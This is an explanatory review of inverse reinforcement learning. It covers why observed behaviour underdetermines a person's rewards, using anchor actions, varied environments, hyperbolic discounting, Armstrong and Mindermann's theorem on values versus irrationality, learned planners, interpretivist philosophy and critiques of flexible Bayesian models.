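These results are about guarantees, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. A modeller who prefers small, simple rewards would never propose rewards of plus and minus 1,000. But the behaviour cannot rule those rewards out, so she is relying on her preference for simplicity to do it. Some predictions about new circumstances are also the same for every reward in the set.

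### A perfect fit without the agent's reward

The log-probability reward that fitted the café choices perfectly also belongs to this set when β is 1. Van der Laan and colleagues call it a particularly simple representative. To obtain it, a modeller uses the true value of each state as the potential. Shaping then subtracts the value of the current state and adds back the discounted value of the next one, which leaves

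r(s, a) = log π(a | s),

where π is the person's policy. With no future value left to plan for, whatever foresight the person had is now part of the immediate reward for each action.

At the original junction, this reward is −0.31 for turning left and −1.31 for turning right. The difference is 1, as it should be. But the person who likes turning left and the person who likes being in L both get these same numbers. After the roadworks, the numbers still imply a 0.731 probability of turning left for both people. That is correct for the person who likes turning left, but the true probability for the person who likes being in L is now 0.5.

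The recipe works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, including a habit or the behaviour of someone who chose every turn by rolling a loaded die. A perfect fit by an unrestricted reward is therefore no evidence that the person planned, let alone that the modeller has found what they were planning for. The fit can be evidence only if the modeller restricts the rewards she considers.

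### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust show the size of the gap by comparing the unknowns in a model with the choice probabilities that a researcher can observe. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, they count

1 + |S|·(|A| − 1) + |S|²·|A|

unknowns. The 1 is the discount factor, the middle term covers the rewards, and the last term covers the person's beliefs about where each action leads. Behaviour supplies only |S|·(|A| − 1) numbers, because the probability of the last action in each state follows from the others. For 3 states and 2 actions, that makes 22 unknowns against 3 observable probabilities.

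The total depends on what is counted. The formula includes 3 of the 6 rewards and all 18 transition probabilities, although the probabilities for each action must add up to 1. Counting every reward but only the transition probabilities that can vary freely gives 19. Either total is far larger than the 3 measured probabilities, and collecting more data only makes those 3 measurements more precise.

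Even if the modeller knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, she has to find 6 rewards from 3 choice probabilities. She is 3 numbers short, one per state, and Φ also has one value per state. To get a unique reward, she needs information beyond the choices she has already observed.

### What restores a unique reward

Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call it the anchor action. The method uses a relation that Kang derives for the economists' model with β = 1: the value of a state equals the value of any action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. Applied to the anchor action a₀, it gives

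V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀)·V(s′).

There is one equation and one unknown value, V(s), for each state. Once the modeller has solved the equations, she can work out the remaining rewards.

Suppose she assumes a reward of 0 for turning right at the junction and for staying in L or R. L and R then have a value of 0, and the start state has a value of −log 0.269, or 1.31. Turning left has probability 0.731, whose logarithm is −0.31, so turning left has a value of 1.31 − 0.31 = 1. Because L has a value of 0, all of that value must come from the reward for turning left.

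But if the person actually likes being in L, the same steps still give a reward of 1 for turning left. The fit is still perfect, and she can't tell from the data that the anchor is wrong. This is why Rawat and Rust say the assumption is far from innocuous.

An anchor is natural in some settings. When Lee and colleagues modelled people reading serial fiction, they assumed that a reader who abandons a story gets a reward of zero from then on. That seems reasonable for someone who loses interest, but relief at being free of the story, or regret over money already spent on it, would distort the estimated reward for reading on. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more flexible anchor, in which the modeller chooses weights for the actions in advance and fixes the weighted average reward in each state. That average still has to come from something other than the observed choices.

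A modeller can instead restrict the form of the reward, for example, by assuming that it is a weighted sum of a few features, with fewer weights than there are observable choice probabilities. Most shaped rewards then fall outside the permitted family, and the data can often single out one set of weights, but not always. Rawat and Rust report that Abbeel and Ng, who developed an early method for rewards of this form, showed that a policy can match an expert's discounted feature totals without the weights being unique.

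The form a modeller assumes for the reward can also determine the conclusion. At the junction, a modeller who allows rewards only for turning will conclude that turning left is worth 1 more than turning right. One who allows rewards only for being in a place will conclude that each step in L is worth 0.11 more than a step in R. Both models fit perfectly, and each gives a unique value for the difference that determines the choice, but they disagree about what the person likes. Fu and colleagues (2018) proved that a method that uses rewards for states alone can recover the true reward up to a constant, provided that actions have deterministic outcomes. Rawat and Rust reply that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, because what people gain or pay usually depends on what they do.

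Assumptions about beliefs also reduce the number of unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. A researcher can then estimate those probabilities from records of what followed each action. But any error in the person's beliefs will distort the estimated reward, as with the café that the person wrongly thinks is shut. Even correct beliefs don't fully determine the rewards, since the modeller in the small example knew all the transition probabilities and still needed 3 more numbers.

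She had also assumed the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord showed that a researcher can sometimes estimate it from choices, given rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward. Yao and colleagues (2024) recovered both the reward and the discount factor by observing experts who plan over different horizons. In practice, researchers often fix the discount factor in advance.

### Recovering beliefs from a known reward

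A researcher who knows the reward can instead use behaviour to learn about beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of how professional tennis players choose where to serve. The state is the score in the current game, and the action is the direction of the serve. Anderson and colleagues assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they can infer how each server thinks the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning.

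The study estimates players' beliefs by assuming their reward, so it can't also be used to learn their goals. Tennis suits this approach because the rules already define success. The assumed reward would be less accurate for a player who was protecting a sore shoulder or saving a favourite serve for a later game, and this would cause errors in the estimated beliefs. The method would be harder still to apply to someone choosing a career or deciding how often to visit their parents. In those cases we usually want to learn what the person values, which we can't do if we assume the reward in advance.

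### Watching the same person in several environments

Varying the environment adds information without requiring the modeller to assume part of the reward. Cao and colleagues (2021) prove that observing a maximum-entropy agent in two environments is enough to recover its reward up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in where actions lead.

The junction shows why this helps. Before the roadworks, all three rewards in the table gave left a probability of 0.731. Afterwards, they give 0.731, 0.0003 and 0.5, so enough observed choices in the new layout would distinguish them. A result of 0.731 would show that the person prefers the left turn itself and considers L and R equally good. It would not show how pleasant the start is compared with the two destinations, but no choice in either layout depends on that.

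Amin and Singh consider how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's rewards with complete control over where its actions lead. They assume that the agent plans perfectly and that its rewards depend only on the state. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs states up and, for each pair, lets the agent stay in one state or move to the other. The preferred state from each pair goes through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

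The experimenter then measures every other state against these two. In each state, the agent can either stay forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. By halving the range of possible values each time, she soon finds the α at which the agent is indifferent. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the reward of the state being measured is 1 − α at that point.

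Because the experimenter can run these tests in all the states at once, the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the two tournaments need about 7 environments each, and the gambles about 7 more. The experimenter then knows the agent's whole reward function, apart from its scale and zero point, unless the agent is indifferent to everything and just happened to choose this way, which she cannot rule out.

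Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control in practice, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. In their simulations, one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. When the experimenter observes the agent in a single maze, the largest error in the inferred rewards is more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings they found. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and report that this identifies the true reward effectively.

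To use this approach with people, we have to assume that they understand each new environment, because mistaken beliefs would again distort the inferred reward. We also have to assume that their reward stays the same throughout. Somebody who moves to a new city may come to like cycling there, and a modeller who pools the data from both cities would then be fitting a single reward to behaviour that came from two. Small changes in familiar surroundings are less likely to alter what people want, but they provide less of the variation that the proofs require.

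### How the set depends on the planner

How much a modeller can recover about a person's rewards also depends on the person's planner, even when the modeller knows exactly what that planner is. Skalse and Abate classify the ambiguity for the planners that IRL researchers use most often. They let rewards depend on an action's outcome, so moving reward between an action's possible outcomes also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the average stays the same.

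| How the person chooses | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What all the fitting rewards agree on in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice | Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes | How every policy ranks against every other |
| Always optimally, and the modeller sees every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are optimal |
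| Always optimally, but some equally good actions may never appear | A wider range of changes | Not always even which policies are optimal |

If someone always turns left, a modeller can infer only that they prefer left, but if they turn left 73% of the time, she can also infer how strongly they prefer it. Skalse and Abate therefore regard the remaining ambiguity as unproblematic for a softmax chooser in an unchanged environment, since every reward that fits the behaviour ranks policies in the same order. This conclusion depends on the modeller being right about why the person sometimes chooses the worse option, because she infers the strength of the preferences from those mistakes.

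It also depends on the person discounting the future exponentially, so that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive evidence from behavioural science that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number that sets how steep the discounting is. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards come closer.

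They give the example of a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the benefits. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start, because −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's next step depends on whether they foresee the reversal. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner buys it, expecting to exercise, but goes home instead. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate build a softmax version of each planner. They prove that the behaviour of the naive and sophisticated planners identifies the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping. They leave open an exact description for the planner who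 sticks to the plan.

For all three, though, they show that behaviour is generally too ambiguous to determine what an exponential discounter with the same reward should do. The proof covers environments in which every episode ends after a limited number of steps. The exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives the next step divided by the weight they give the present one, which is 0.5 in the gym example. Even then, behaviour is too ambiguous in some environments.

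In the gym example, two different sets of rewards produce the same behaviour. Suppose a naive planner with β = 1 has either the original rewards or rewards of 1 for buying the membership, −2 for exercising and 2 for the benefits. With either set, buying has a perceived value of 1 at the start, and exercising has a perceived value of −1 after that. The person therefore buys the membership with probability 0.731 and then exercises with probability 0.269 in both cases.

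An assistant that planned for this person with a steady discount factor of 0.9 would need to know whether they had the original or the alternative rewards. With the original rewards, buying and exercising has a total value of −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the assistant should help the person get to the gym. With the alternative rewards, buying and exercising is worth 0.82, while buying the membership and going home is worth 1. A person with these rewards likes being a member but has little interest in getting fit, so the assistant should let them stay at home.

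## The case that behaviour cannot separate values from irrationality

The results about sets of rewards all assume that the modeller knows how the person plans, but with real people she doesn't. When someone buys a gym membership and then stays at home, she has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it from a single record of behaviour. Some critics of inverse planning argue that no amount of behaviour can determine both. If they are right, a model can fit perfectly and still represent someone's mistakes as values, or their values as mistakes.

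### Any reward fits under some planner

The mathematical form of this objection comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into the person's policy, p(R) = π. For simplicity, they assume that the person takes one definite action in each state and that the modeller already knows the whole policy. She can predict everything the person will do, so more observation would teach her nothing. She still has to choose among the pairs that produce this policy, which they call compatible pairs.

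Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, and so does every planner that can produce π. The first part holds because any reward can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The second part covers a perfectly rational planner, which can produce any behaviour because the reward can favour whatever the person did.

Suppose a man who walks to and from work hates getting wet but also dislikes carrying an umbrella he doesn't need. Each morning he looks out of the window and takes the umbrella only if it is already raining. When the morning is dry but rain is forecast for later, he leaves it at home and gets soaked. Most people would say that he wants to stay dry and makes the mistake of relying on the view from the window instead of the forecast.

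Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy equally well. The first has an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, and a reward of zero. The second has a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third has an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does. The table shows all three pairs for the two kinds of wet day, along with the sensible explanation and its reverse.

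| Explanation | Planner | Reward if it is already raining (take / leave) | Reward if it is dry but rain is forecast (take / leave) | What an assistant pursuing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Judges the day by the window | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Give him the umbrella on both days |
| Indifferent | Takes it if it is raining, whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Give it to him only if it is already raining |
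| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Give it to him only if it is dry but rain is forecast |
| Sensible, reversed | Judges by the window and aims for the worst result | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Hide it on both days |

All five explanations predict exactly what the man does. Watching him in a second environment would not help the modeller choose between them, although it can help when she knows the planner. If he moves to a drier city, she can extend each planner and reward to cover what he does there.

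In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until the modeller supplies P(p), her prior over the ways in which people plan. Suppose she considers two planners, one that judges by the window and one that is perfect, with a probability of 0.5 each. She also considers two rewards, one for staying dry and the greedy pair's reward for whatever the man does. The perfect planner would produce his behaviour only with the greedy pair's reward, but the window planner would produce it with either. The likelihoods are therefore 0.5 for staying dry and 1 for the alternative. With equal priors on the rewards, the probability that he wants to stay dry is only 0.33. If she starts out 99% sure that he wants to stay dry, it is 0.98. The behaviour is the same in both calculations.

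Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly an assistant could do when it doesn't know the reward. A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best possible policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Suppose the assistant chooses between two actions on a single morning, with rewards between −1 and 1. In the worst case, it chooses an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1, for a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever action was better, and no other rule guarantees less. The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical error would be this large.

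They apply the same framework to manipulation. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, one compatible pair describes them as rationally pursuing a new desire. Another describes the advert as overriding their judgement without changing their desires. An advertising system that used the first explanation would conclude that its manipulation had served the buyer well.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right explanation

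Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that scientists' usual preference for simpler theories does not solve the problem, even though the degenerate pairs look contrived. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. A program that has the policy can produce each degenerate pair with a few extra instructions. For the indifferent pair, it returns the policy and a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it scores an action 1 if the policy would choose it, and adds a loop that picks the action with the highest score. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has a million bits and each of these conversions adds at most 200. Every compatible pair then has at least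 999,800 bits, and the degenerate pairs have at most 1,000,200.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the length of the description, and the predicted behaviour stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. Engineers often program machines to minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward, and the two versions are about equally long. But an assistant that treated the penalties as rewards would do the opposite of what the person wants. Two cancelling minus signs would be harmless in a physical theory, because its predictions would not change, but they matter here because the assistant acts on the reward without the planner.

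Both proofs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a language could be designed to write the sensible pair as the single character 0 and make every other pair extremely long. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express the basic conversions briefly, as ordinary languages can. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open question.

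The proofs also show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, and even a small difference in length can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. A degenerate pair is more probable than the sensible pair only if the sensible pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture.

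One of their arguments for it uses an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how large this bias is in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy fixes what a person pays but not how much of the price is a mistake, so the sensible pair seems to contain information that the policy does not. They add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values despite a very long search.

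These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If people plan towards goals, the shortest program for someone's policy may work by running their actual planner on their actual reward. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would have to contain the sensible pair. A simplicity prior might then pick the sensible pair, although the reversed pair would be only a few bits longer and could be shorter in a different language. The theorems don't establish whether human minds are organised this way.

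Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Choosing only for the simplest reward gives a reward of zero, and choosing only for the simplest planner gives something like the greedy planner. Penalising long running times does not exclude the indifferent planner, which only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a modeller could still combine them, using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

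### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He assumes the modeller has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and needs to find only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

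If a machine only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert's behaviour is a better one. But a machine meant to do better than people has to leave out some parts of their behaviour, and a model can be accurate without identifying which parts. Christiano therefore considers the model of people's errors central to the task, although researchers have usually treated it as a detail and assumed some form of random noise.

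He doubts that people are rational agents plus noise. In his view, human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. He accepts simple error models for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question was badly defined.

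Christiano's argument proves less than the theorem, but it does not rely on any measure of simplicity. Even if the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour divided neatly into parts, someone would still have to specify which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

### Building in the assumptions that people share

People regularly judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. A neighbour who sees a man come home soaked will not conclude that he wanted to get wet. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they argue that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small number of them into machines.

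*Normative assumptions*, a 2017 post by Armstrong about regret, points out that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value. Regret is one possible basis for an assumption. If the man later says that he should have taken the umbrella, a modeller who treats regret as a sign of a mistake can reject the greedy pair. That assumption will sometimes mislead her, because people also regret sensible bets that happened to lose. Another post by Armstrong with the same title considers people's answers to questions, their emotions and the stories they tell about themselves.

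It is uncertain how many assumptions a machine would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which programmers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and these labels allow the algorithm to learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain far more information. Without the labels, a psychology paper is only more human behaviour, and the algorithm could predict that somebody would write it without treating its contents as true. In a talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of this work might be the hardest and the remaining 98% easy.

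In his pessimistic case, tastes and biases overlap too much for a few labels to separate them. He argues that anchoring is very close to a taste, and that in both cases a detail of the situation can change how much someone will pay for chocolate. He sees much less in common between anchoring and hindsight bias or racial bias. An algorithm that learned from a handful of examples might therefore draw the line in the wrong place. A more intelligent algorithm would have the same problem, because the examples don't determine where the line should go.

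Programmers can also add such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong's example is a clickbait filter. When the filter removes an article that a programmer thinks is fine, the programmer treats this as a bug and fixes it based on their own idea of what readers want. This often works because people's values are fairly similar, but it is less likely to work when the users differ from the programmers.

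### Learning how people plan

A modeller might hope to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people whose rewards they knew, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Rohin Shah had introduced one of Armstrong's posts, on whether a machine could learn biases and rewards together, and summed up its answer as "Not without more assumptions." He and his colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and that either the modeller knows the reward for some tasks or the person is close to optimal.

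The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One person planned optimally. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where a move would lead, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which takes in a grid and a reward and returns a policy. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that would explain behaviour on another 1,000. In the other method, which had no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

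They scored each method by calculating the best plan for the reward it inferred and measuring how much of the available true reward that plan would earn. They also tested how often the method predicted a person's actions after the walls moved. Prediction scores could not be very high, because several actions were often equally good. The table averages both measures over the twelve simulated people.

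| How the planner was chosen | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Assumed to use softmax choice | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learned together with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| Learned in alternation with the rewards, from scratch | −3.9% | 61.0% |

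When Shah and colleagues supplied either known rewards or a near-optimal start, learning the planner gave better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong planner. Without either, the inferred rewards were nearly worthless. Yet the network that learned everything together from scratch predicted behaviour better than any other method for all twelve people. Its predictions held up in a changed environment even though its inferred reward was wrong, much as one would fear given the theorem.

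The result for this network needs some caution because its reported reward score is, oddly, identical for all twelve people. But the alternating version also predicted about as well as the methods that worked, and its reward scores ranged from −8.7% to −0.8%.

The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For the optimal person, an exact planning calculation led to a reward that earned 98.1%, compared with 86 to 89% for the successful learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that imprecise planning lost much more than learning people's biases gained. This holds for the people without noise, but over all twelve the exact calculation averaged only 71.9%, because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones. The researchers recommend a compromise between learning from data and building in known biases, and they stress that they tested simple simulated tasks and no real people.

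Later researchers have changed particular assumptions about the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on evidence that people plan with a simplified picture of a task and that attention affects what they include in it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with the human feedback that companies use to train AI systems, criticises earlier methods for setting one level of rationality for a whole scenario. This gives less weight to the people who avoided a bias as well as to those who fell for it. A modeller has to know which answers are biased to tell the two groups apart.

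*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning, whereas earlier attempts to model human error, it notes, treat a person's policy as fixed. Without accounting for learning, a beginner's early mistakes could look like preferences that later changed. By the theorem, each of these approaches must still rely on some assumption that no one can check from behaviour alone.

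### Evidence from reports and from inside the head

If the modeller asks the man whether he wanted to get wet, his answer is another action, so the complete policy already includes it. The greedy pair can fit that answer by adding a reward for saying that he wanted to stay dry. The answer helps show what he wanted only if the modeller assumes that people usually mean what they say.

In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated preferences, so the comparison could expose some biases. Martin accepts that the modeller would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, but perhaps much less than without this comparison.

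Neuroscience could provide evidence that behaviour cannot, because two people may act identically while their brains do different things. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could see in her brain activity that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50%, we would know that she wanted the money. But to see that, we would already have to know which brain activity represented her chance of winning.

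In his talk, Armstrong makes the same point with a diagram of an agent whose knowledge and preferences jointly produce its actions. Without labels, the two can swap places and the diagram stays the same. His post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. Although we know everything about how the agent works, we could describe it as wanting to press whichever button the switch selects, or as wanting to press the first one all along while the outsider interferes.

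Real brains have much more structure than these examples, so a theory of how someone plans has more facts to match. A recording might show that the man never considered the forecast, which would count against the idea that he chose to get wet. Armstrong agrees that each fact about structure rules out many explanations, but doubts that structure alone will leave only one.

A planner is a rule for what someone would do with any reward, but the man's policy shows only what he does with the one he has. Researchers can get another kind of evidence by giving people a goal and watching how they pursue it, as they did in the virtual balancing task. The researchers then have to assume that people adopted the goal and that they plan the same way for their own goals.

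### Whether rationality is part of having values

So far, both sides have assumed that a person has one true planner and one true reward, and have disagreed about whether anyone can find them. Interpretivist philosophers reject this assumption. On their view, to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that those beliefs and desires make the best sense of. If so, no hidden fact could make the anti-greedy explanation correct.

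In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson considers someone trying to interpret an unfamiliar language. What a speaker's sentences mean depends on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither, much as the modeller knows neither the planner nor the reward. Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter takes speakers to be mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He argues that if we can't interpret a creature this way, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all, so he doesn't regard the principle as an optimistic guess about people.

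In a 1974 paper with the same title, David Lewis starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks how they determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is roughly that Karl should believe and want what would be reasonable for someone with his history.

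In the umbrella example, assuming that people act for good reasons rules out the anti-greedy explanation. But it also favours the greedy explanation over the sensible one, because a man who wants to get soaked whenever the forecast is bad has made no mistake. Lewis's principle of charity favours the sensible explanation, since hardly anyone with an ordinary history would want to get soaked, while many people wrongly expect a dry morning to stay dry. The interpreter therefore needs assumptions about what people want as well as about how rational they are.

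Daniel Dennett defends the intentional stance on the grounds that it predicts behaviour well. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description gets some details wrong. "He takes the umbrella if it is raining" is a short description of the man's mornings. "He wants to stay dry" also predicts that he will shelter in doorways and walk around puddles, so it describes much more of his life for little extra length. But Dennett accepts that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them right.

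Interpretivism removes some of the indeterminacy. If charity is part of what it means to have values, a modeller can dismiss the anti-greedy and reversed explanations without proving them false. But she still has to write the standards of charity into her model, where they serve the same purpose as Armstrong's normative assumptions. Lewis believed that finding two perfect but substantially different interpretations of Karl would show that some constraints were still missing. Even if he was right, somebody would have to find those constraints before a machine could use them.

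Charity also gives less guidance when reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who simply weighted the value of each sum by its probability would make both choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which answers were rational and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

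One charitable interpreter could say that people who make both choices give too much weight to the 1% chance of nothing. Another could say that they want to avoid the disappointment of losing a sure million. An assistant relying on the first interpretation would overrule one of the choices, while an assistant relying on the second would respect both.

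## The case that flexible Bayesian models fit too easily

Even when a modeller has chosen a sensible planner, a good fit to someone's choices is little evidence about that person if she could have adjusted the model to fit different choices too. Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades, most fiercely over Bayesian models of the mind, which include Bayesian inverse planning.

### What a model could not have fitted

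Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that researchers often believe a theory because it closely fits the data. They call this a mistake when the theory has free parameters, numbers that a researcher can adjust to match the data. Before a good fit raises their confidence in a theory, readers need to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely other outcomes were.

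Suppose someone chooses between café A and café B on four mornings: a dry one alone, a dry one with a friend, a rainy one alone and a rainy one with a friend. The four choices can form 16 patterns. A rigid model, in which the person always goes to a favourite café, can fit only two of them. A flexible model with three adjustable weights, one for a general leaning towards A and two for how rain and company change it, can fit 14. It fails only if the person goes to one café when there is rain or company but not both, and to the other café otherwise.

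The person goes to A every time, and both models fit perfectly. If all 16 patterns are equally likely when a model is false, the rigid model had a 2 in 16 chance of fitting by luck, so the fit multiplies the odds that it is true by 8. The flexible model had a 14 in 16 chance, so the fit multiplies its odds by only 1.14. A reader who gave each model a 50% chance of being true should now give the rigid one 89% and the flexible one 53%.

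A good fit supports the rigid model less if the data are unreliable. Suppose a neighbour reports the four choices from memory and gets each one wrong 20% of the time. If the rigid model treats either café as equally likely to be the favourite, the same four reports of A raise the model's probability from 50% to only 77%. A good fit also provides less support if the outcome was likely anyway. If 80% of people would go to the same café all four times even without a fixed favourite, perhaps because the other one is far away, a perfect fit raises the rigid model's probability from 50% to only 56%.

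Roberts and Pashler also claim that no theory supported mainly by good fits seems to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that Kepler's theory clearly constrained what astronomers could observe, so the data might well have contradicted it, and that the three examples from psychology are flawed. The argument about probabilities doesn't depend on this historical dispute, which is hard to settle because Roberts and Pashler can reclassify a successful theory as one that the data might well have contradicted.

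### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

A Bayesian model of the mind explains what people perceive, judge or do as a good inference from their prior beliefs and the evidence, combined with a utility for each result. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that researchers can adjust the priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many ways that they can make almost any behaviour look close to optimal. They say that if the data had come out differently, researchers would have built a different Bayesian model and still concluded that the behaviour was close to optimal.

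Jones and Love made a related complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). Hahn's *The Bayesian boom* (2014) summarises it as the complaint that most of these models are poorly constrained because they use neither measurements of the environment nor data about mental processes. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on Jones and Love's article, sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless researchers constrain the priors, likelihoods and utilities. For example, a modeller can assign a high utility to whatever the person did, as in the greedy explanation of the man with the umbrella.

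The problem also arises in very simple tasks. Zednik and Jäkel's *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* describes an experiment in which people see white bars and sort them into two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 cm in length and bars in category B average 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. To make as few mistakes as possible, a participant should answer A for anything shorter than 11 cm and B for anything longer, but participants often lean towards one answer.

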